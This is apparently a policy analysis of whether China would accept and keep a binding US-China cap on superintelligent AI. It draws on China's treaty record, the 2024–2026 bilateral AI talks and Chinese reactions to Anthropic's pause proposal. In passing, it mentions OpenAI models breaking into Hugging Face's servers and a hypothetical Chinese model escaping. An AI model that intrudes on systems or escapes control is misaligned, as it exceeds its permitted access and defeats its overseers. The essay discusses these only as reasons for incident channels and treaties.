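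China accepted an amendment in 2021 that requires factories to destroy HFC-23. EFCTC's *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel* (2025), an industry body's summary of findings by the protocol's scientists, says China reported emissions of 900 tonnes for 2023. Measurements showed that eastern China alone emitted about 4,700 tonnes more than that, bringing its total to over six times the reported amount.

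The HFC-23 probably comes from known factories rather than hidden ones. EHN's *China’s chemical plants release dangerous greenhouse gas far above reported levels* reports that China had already installed incinerators with United Nations help. It attributes the emissions to weak enforcement and to the amendment's wording, which requires destruction only "to the extent practicable". CFC-11 was banned outright, so any new production was clearly a violation, but a factory that releases HFC-23 can argue that destroying it wasn't practicable. An AI treaty that required companies to take "reasonable" precautions would be similarly hard to enforce.

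Seven countries in north-western Europe have also underreported their HFC-23 emissions. According to the same summary, they emitted about 150 tonnes in 2023, roughly seven times what they had reported. That was far less than China emitted, but they understated their emissions by a similar proportion.

### The South China Sea ruling

China's most open defiance of a binding decision came in a territorial dispute rather than one over technology. In 2013 the Philippines brought a case against China under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China had ratified in 1996. In July 2016 the tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea. China, which had refused to take part, declared the ruling null and void. It kept the artificial islands it had built, and its coast guard has continued to obstruct Philippine vessels.

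China argued that the tribunal had no authority over the dispute because in 2006 China had used its right to opt out of compulsory rulings on sea boundaries. The tribunal rejected most of this argument, and its decision is final under the convention. China did not comply, which shows that it does not always follow international rulings.

The case is strong evidence that Beijing will ignore an outside body when it thinks a core interest is at stake. It is weaker evidence of how China would treat a limit it had negotiated itself, because Chinese leaders never believed they had agreed to let judges decide this question. An AI treaty would be safer if each side could respond directly to a violation than if it depended on China obeying a court. A side could, for example, hold back chips or restart its own training.

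### The record of other great powers

France behaved much like China on nuclear weapons. It refused the 1963 test ban, continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 despite an order from the International Court of Justice, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty the same year as China. This suggests China's early refusals had more to do with being a latecomer to nuclear weapons than with its political system. France later went further than China by ratifying the comprehensive test ban and dismantling its test site.

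The United States has also rejected international rulings and left agreements. In 1986 the same court found that it had broken international law by mining Nicaragua's harbours and arming rebels there. Washington refused to accept the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. It withdrew from a treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. It also finished destroying its chemical weapons in 2023, eleven years after the final deadline, though openly and under inspection.

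The worst known violation was by the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. Russia later declared that it had destroyed all its chemical weapons, but within months its agents used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Russia also continued producing CFCs until 2000, despite a 1996 deadline to stop.

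No proven Chinese violation of an arms treaty compares to the Soviet programme. China's record is closer to that of an ordinary great power, which keeps most of its agreements but resists those that threaten its security or status. That is still a poor reason to trust it without inspections, because the Soviet case shows how much a government can hide under a ban that nobody checks. Chinese officials could reasonably cite American withdrawals from agreements to question whether Washington would keep its own promises.

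### What the record suggests about AI

Leaving out the South China Sea ruling, China joined or signed five of the seven limits in the first table. Those five required comparatively small sacrifices, because China already had the weapons in question, had little need for them, or received money and time to give up the technology. It refused the two that would have restricted its nuclear forces while other countries were well ahead. The record therefore doesn't imply a five in seven chance that China would accept a limit on AI.

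A cap on AI that froze the American lead would resemble the two cases in which China refused, while a cap with one ceiling for both countries, access to chips and time to adjust would look more like the Montreal Protocol. The historical record therefore suggests that China's answer would depend largely on the terms.

Even the favourable cases may be a poor guide to how China would treat limits on superintelligence. All five accessions came between 1984 and 1997, when China was poorer and wanted acceptance abroad. Under Xi, China is stronger and needs approval less. It did accept the amendment on greenhouse gases in 2021, but that required much less sacrifice than giving up superintelligence would if its leaders wanted to build it.

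China completed its planned nuclear tests before it signed the test ban, and the other nuclear powers had done most of theirs much earlier. During negotiations on AI, China and the United States would have the same incentive to finish their largest training runs first. This would be more dangerous than a last round of nuclear tests, which left the world about as safe as before, because a last round of training could produce the system that the treaty was supposed to prevent. Negotiators would probably need a temporary freeze on large training runs while they talked.

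Cheating on AI limits would also have to be detected differently, because a training run releases no gas that a station in South Korea can measure, as CFC-11 production did. Very large data centres are visible from space and use enormous amounts of electricity, so they may be easier to find than an illegal foam factory, but small ones would be much harder to find. Outsiders would also need to detect cheating faster. About five years passed between the first signs of the CFC-11 rise and its public exposure, while a modest hidden cluster could break the MIRI draft's cap in under two weeks.

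Beijing could police a few large AI companies more easily than thousands of foam producers, but it could also shield them if it wanted to cheat. The unresolved accusation about 2020 is therefore more relevant to AI than the proven CFC-11 case.

China's leaders might treat superintelligence like ozone-depleting chemicals or like nuclear weapons, depending on what they think it would do. Ozone loss harms every country, including the one that causes it, and a foam company that cheats gains only a little money. Nuclear weapons gave China security against stronger rivals, and it refused to accept limits that would have kept it from building them. Leaders who believed that nobody could control a superintelligence would have reason to accept limits, as China did on ozone-depleting chemicals, but those who expected to control it would be more likely to refuse, as China did when it rejected the Partial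 Test Ban Treaty in 1963.

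## What China has agreed to and refused in talks on AI

Chinese and American officials have held formal talks on AI since May 2024. China has agreed to keep talking, to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. It has declined to endorse two international documents on military AI. None of these agreements limits how powerful a Chinese AI system may become. But the American government has rejected international control of AI, so the talks have never tested whether China would accept such a limit.

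| Occasion | What China did | Does it bind China? | Can outsiders check it? | Cost to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Attended, and objected to chip controls | No | Only that officials met | Almost none |
| Summits on military AI, Seoul 2024 and Spain 2026 | Declined to endorse either document | The texts bound nobody | No | Some criticism for declining |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | Affirmed human control over nuclear use | No | No | Small |
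| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Proposed a narrow definition of unacceptable weapons | No | Hardly | Almost none |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | Agreed to start a government dialogue | No | Only that officials meet | Almost none |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | Agreed to a regular dialogue and an incident channel | No | Partly, if an incident becomes public | Possible embarrassment |
| Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 | Called for coordination; made a military pledge, according to Washington | No published text | No | Small, if the pledge covers only major operations |

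### From Geneva to Lima

President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement. The White House said the Americans had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and Chinese officials said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

According to *The Economist*, the Chinese refused to discuss safety at the 2024 Geneva meeting until Washington lifted its chip controls. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, describes more of a mismatch than a flat refusal. The Americans sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, and the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted to end the export controls. On either account, China put chips ahead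 of safety. But the Americans had come to discuss risks, so the meeting is weak evidence of how China would have answered a proposal for a mutual cap.

China and the United States also supported each other's resolutions on AI at the UN General Assembly in 2024. The American one was about safe and trustworthy systems, and the Chinese one was about helping developing countries. Both were non-binding and left out military uses. In February 2025 China signed the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which the United States refused to sign.

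The most specific pledge came in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was a statement, not a treaty, and outsiders can't verify it because an inspector can't tell whether an officer made an independent judgment or accepted a computer's advice. Xi also gave up little by agreeing, since a leader who keeps tight personal control of the armed forces is unlikely to want a machine to start a nuclear war.

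The pledge allows AI in the steps before that decision. A Chinese commander could order a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported an incoming attack, and this would not break the pledge. In an essay in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, writes that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is "unrealistic" and that both countries should consider AI's potential benefits there.

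The second round of the Geneva talks never took place. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says the talks stalled when Trump's second term began in early 2025.

### Military AI

About 60 countries endorsed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" at a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024. China sent a delegation but didn't endorse it. China had endorsed a more modest text at the previous summit, in The Hague, and Xi made the nuclear pledge two months after Seoul. Both count against reading China's refusal of even a non-binding text as a sign of deep reluctance. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, China and the United States both declined to endorse the declaration.

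China's position on autonomous weapons is more relevant to a limit on superintelligence, because it shows how Beijing defines an AI system that nobody should have. In 2018 Chinese diplomats at the UN said they wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. In a 2022 working paper, China gave "unacceptable" autonomous weapons five characteristics:

- They are lethal.
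- No human intervenes at any point while they carry out a task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill regardless of conditions and targets.
- They learn and expand their abilities beyond what humans expect.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, the definition covers almost no weapon an army would buy. A drone that chooses its own targets would be acceptable as long as someone could switch it off. China could therefore support a ban based on this definition without giving up anything it wanted.

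A treaty that defined superintelligence as an AI system nobody could stop would have the same weakness as Zhang Jun's "stop button", because any developer who believed its off switch worked could go ahead. A ban on use alone would also come too late. China's position on autonomous weapons is therefore modest evidence that Beijing would resist limits on development. Washington has been no more willing to give up these weapons, since it has long opposed a binding treaty on them.

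### Three meetings in 2026

During Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on "best practices" to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". The Fudan University researchers noted that this protocol is directed at terrorists and criminals and places no limits on either state.

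Trump said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Before boarding his plane home, he had said first that chip controls "didn't come up" in Beijing and then that they "did come up", so his accounts of private talks with Xi need support from another source.

The meeting in Washington from 23 to 25 September produced the most detailed agreement on AI. The seventh item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) sets up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House text, which is nearly the same but calls the technology "super intelligence" and says the exchange would take place by November.

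The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua kept "AI", and according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), the foreign ministry said only that it respected Trump's term and attached importance to it. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore about AI in general, and its name is not evidence that the two governments are negotiating over systems far more intelligent than people.

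The incident channel could be useful because governments may struggle to tell an AI malfunction from a deliberate attack, as Xiao Qian, another Tsinghua scholar, warns in the collection by Xiao and colleagues. If an American model broke into a Chinese company's servers, as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's, Washington could use the channel to explain quickly that it had not ordered an attack. But the White House did not say what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

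A channel is also useful only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing gave up almost nothing by agreeing to set up an AI channel, but using it to report that a Chinese model had escaped would reveal a weakness to a rival.

Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. American accounts go much further. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

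Bessent described a more specific pledge the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version is much broader and could affect air defences and drones that have to react within seconds. The second covers decisions that leaders would expect to make themselves anyway.

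Xinhua's account doesn't mention guardrails or a military pledge. Its summaries are short, so the omission doesn't prove that Trump and Bessent exaggerated. Xi may have agreed to something in conversation that Beijing preferred not to publish. But a promise is easier to drop if the government hasn't acknowledged it, and Chinese officers can't carry it out unless they have been told to. Until China confirms the military pledge in writing, it is weaker evidence than the Lima statement.

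Neither Xinhua's summary nor the report of Bessent's interview mentions a session of the AI dialogue that was due that month, so these sources don't show whether it took place. Even if it took place on time, that would show only that China had kept a promise to talk. The two governments could say more in the action plan for their relationship, which they agreed in Shenzhen to draw up, or when Trump and Xi meet again, which they expect to do in Miami in mid-December.

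### Experts outside government

Unofficial talks have been much steadier than official ones. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds on AI and security since October 2019. These talks continued while the official dialogue was stopped, and produced three reports on AI terminology. Agreed definitions would be valuable in a treaty, because undefined words have caused trouble in the nuclear test ban.

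Some ideas from these circles resemble later official agreements. Before the Beijing summit, Xiao called for better communication about major AI incidents, and the governments agreed to a channel in September. Sun suggested extending the Lima principle from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems, which is close to the pledge that Bessent described in November. These cases suggest that official talks on a subject may follow when unofficial experts from both countries start discussing it. They don't prove that the scholars influenced the governments, because incident hotlines and human control are fairly obvious ideas.

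Xiao and Sun list testing, risk assessment, crisis communication and shared red lines for nuclear systems, but neither proposes that China and the United States cap training. Sun says that even in the military field it's better to deepen existing principles than to rush into substantive talks. Xiao and Sun may privately favour a cap and consider it too ambitious to propose. Still, scholars who promote cooperation with the United States would be among the people in China most likely to suggest one, so its absence from their proposals suggests that a cap was not close to the official agenda in mid-2026.

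### How Chinese experts answered the calls to slow down

In 2026 American companies gave China something more specific to respond to. On 4 June Anthropic warned that AI might be able to design and train its own successors within two years. It called on leading laboratories in several countries to slow down or pause together if they could verify one another's compliance.

The most detailed Chinese reply is Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by five researchers at a centre on AI governance in Shanghai. They understood that Anthropic was not asking anyone to stop alone, and that the plan would need both the United States and China. They still thought it would fail, for several reasons:

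- **Verification:** A laboratory could keep training in a private data centre, and outsiders can't easily see improvements in algorithms.
- **Speed:** New models appear every few weeks or months, so several generations could arrive while governments negotiated.
- **Coverage:** Thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source developers work on AI, and no agreement would reach them all.
- **Motive:** Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares three days before its appeal. A reputation for safety could raise its value, and a pause could protect its lead.
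- **National interest:** Major states treat fast progress in AI as a security need, and none wants to restrict itself voluntarily.

The practical objections are weaker against a treaty between governments than against a pact between companies. A start-up with a few dozen chips can't do the largest training runs, so a cap on computation would not need to cover every developer. A cap would also stay in force when a new model came out, though better algorithms would slowly weaken it. The strongest objection is that private data centres are hard to monitor, which is an argument for inspections.

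The point about national interest is more serious because it also applies to treaties. But the researchers stated it as a fact about all major states and gave no evidence about what China's leaders would do if the United States accepted the same limit. They wrote that company appeals were unlikely to work "without state-level enforcement", which leaves open whether states could make a pause work. Most of the critics they quoted were American, including Trump's adviser David Sacks and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

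Their suspicion of Anthropic is probably more typical of Chinese opinion than their technical arguments are. They pointed out that the company released a powerful new model, Fable 5, five days after asking for a slowdown, and described it as deeply involved in American national security work. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, and the researchers remarked drily that Trump and his commerce secretary had perhaps read the pause proposal closely. To people in Shanghai, an American safety measure can look much like an attempt to keep technology from China.

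Later replies were also mostly hostile, including Guo Jiakun's "fear-mongering" remark in September and Gao Wen's defence of development in December, though Xue Lan was more sympathetic. None of these replies was a response to the American government.

Chinese companies, including Zhipu and Moonshot, kept building stronger models. American companies did too, including those whose leaders had called for a slower pace, so this is weak evidence about whether Chinese firms would obey a limit that covered everyone.

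### The offer that Washington hasn't made

Every Chinese reply so far has come while the American government was rejecting limits of its own. CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026) reported that Trump called international control of AI a "globalist scheme" on 22 September, two days before hosting Xi at the White House. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

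The two presidents repeated their positions in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi's call for AI to stay under human control. Xi asked for "communication and coordination", which falls far short of a cap. He could also call for cooperation safely, because he knew Trump wouldn't respond by demanding inspectors in Chinese data centres. His remarks therefore don't show that he wants a binding limit and that Trump is the only obstacle.

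Neither Xinhua's list of the September agreements nor the AI section of the White House text contains a cap. Washington could have raised one in private, but that would have contradicted its public position. Kratsios objected to global governance but supported "diplomacy and dialogue" in the same message, so Washington might accept a deal between two governments even though it would reject a new international agency.

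If China has not been offered a deal, the lack of one is almost no evidence about whether it would accept. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 2 percent chance of Washington offering a mutual, inspected cap in 2026, and that a willing Chinese government would have had an 80 percent chance of accepting the offer by the end of the year, compared with 5 percent for an unwilling one. The chance of ending the year without a deal would then be 98.4 percent with a willing government and 99.9 percent with an unwilling one.

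| What Washington did | Chance of no deal if China is willing | Chance of no deal if China is unwilling | Effect of no deal on a 25% estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably offered nothing (2% chance of an offer) | 98.4% | 99.9% | Stays at about 25% |
| Certainly made an offer | 20% | 95% | Falls to about 7% |

The absence of an agreement does not show that China would refuse one, because Washington has not offered it a draft treaty. For the same reason, Xi's calls for cooperation do not show that China is ready to sign. They would be stronger evidence if he repeated them after receiving a draft.

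China's official texts don't propose a cap on AI, although Beijing could have proposed one at little risk. Trump would almost certainly have refused, and Beijing could have blamed Washington for the failure. It did much the same in 1963, when it called for total nuclear disarmament. That it hasn't done so with AI is mild evidence of reluctance. If 30 percent of willing governments and 15 percent of unwilling ones would have proposed a cap by now, the lack of a proposal lowers the estimated chance that China is willing from 25 percent to about 22 percent.

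The drop is small because a willing government would also have reasons to wait. A proposal from the country with fewer chips could look like an admission that it was losing. Asia Times reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining an advantage. Bessent said China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. When each side sees the other's interest in talks as weakness, neither has much reason to make the first offer.

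### Whether Beijing is playing for time

Sceptics think China uses these talks to gain time and loosen American controls. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* took this view of the Beijing summit, saying that Xi's talk of "strategic stability" appeared aimed at extending the trade truce, preventing new tariffs and export controls, and giving China more time and strategic space. The Chinese delegation's focus in Geneva on chips fits this view well.

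The later record supports only part of it. The summits of 2026 helped extend the trade truce to 10 January 2027, but they didn't stop Washington from tightening its rules on rented chips in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. China has also shown less interest in the finished chips that Washington will let it buy. Bessent complained of a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200. Beijing may still want the controls on chipmaking machines lifted, but buying H200s is evidently not its main reason for talking.

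Talks also do little to help China catch up in AI, because American companies keep training models while diplomats meet. But if treaty negotiations included a temporary freeze, the United States would give up progress during the talks, and China could benefit from dragging them out even if it never intended to sign. Negotiators could reduce that risk by giving the freeze an end date and applying it to both sides.

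The Fudan University researchers called chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity". Anyone can see whether Washington approves a sale, but a sale shows only whether the two countries will trade. China could buy every chip on offer and still reject binding limits on superintelligent AI. It could also accept limits while refusing the chips to protect its own industry.

### The case for starting small

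Singer argues for narrow talks on how to test models for the most extreme risks, because AI tests are still immature and vary between laboratories. The two countries could compare how they organise red teams, groups of experts who try to make a model misbehave. They would not share the prompts that make a model reveal sensitive data, or biological knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. American companies would advise their government on what it could safely disclose.

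Singer thinks this has become possible because China has invested more in safety since Geneva. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's. Chinese officials who have seen these results no longer have to rely on an American company's claims about the dangers.

Singer would reject any exchange of chips for safety commitments, and he considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. His plan therefore doesn't treat narrow talks as a first step toward a cap, though others could use them that way. A limit on what models can do would need tests that both countries trusted. Even a cap on computation would need officials who had worked together and knew whom to call.

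Advocates of a halt have good reason to worry that small agreements will replace large ones. Both governments could cite a testing programme as proof that they were dealing with the danger, and keep developing the technology. The nuclear powers did something similar after 1963, when they moved their tests underground and continued to develop new weapons for decades. If superintelligence is only a few years away, slow confidence-building steps might not lead to a binding limit in time.

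A Chinese agreement to discuss testing would barely change the estimated chance that China would accept a cap, because a government with no intention of accepting one would also be happy to discuss testing. The details of what China disclosed would be more informative. China could take part in a general seminar on methods without giving anything up. Letting American experts test an unreleased Chinese model, in return for the same access to an American one, would expose a valuable secret and accustom both governments to the kind of inspection a cap would require.
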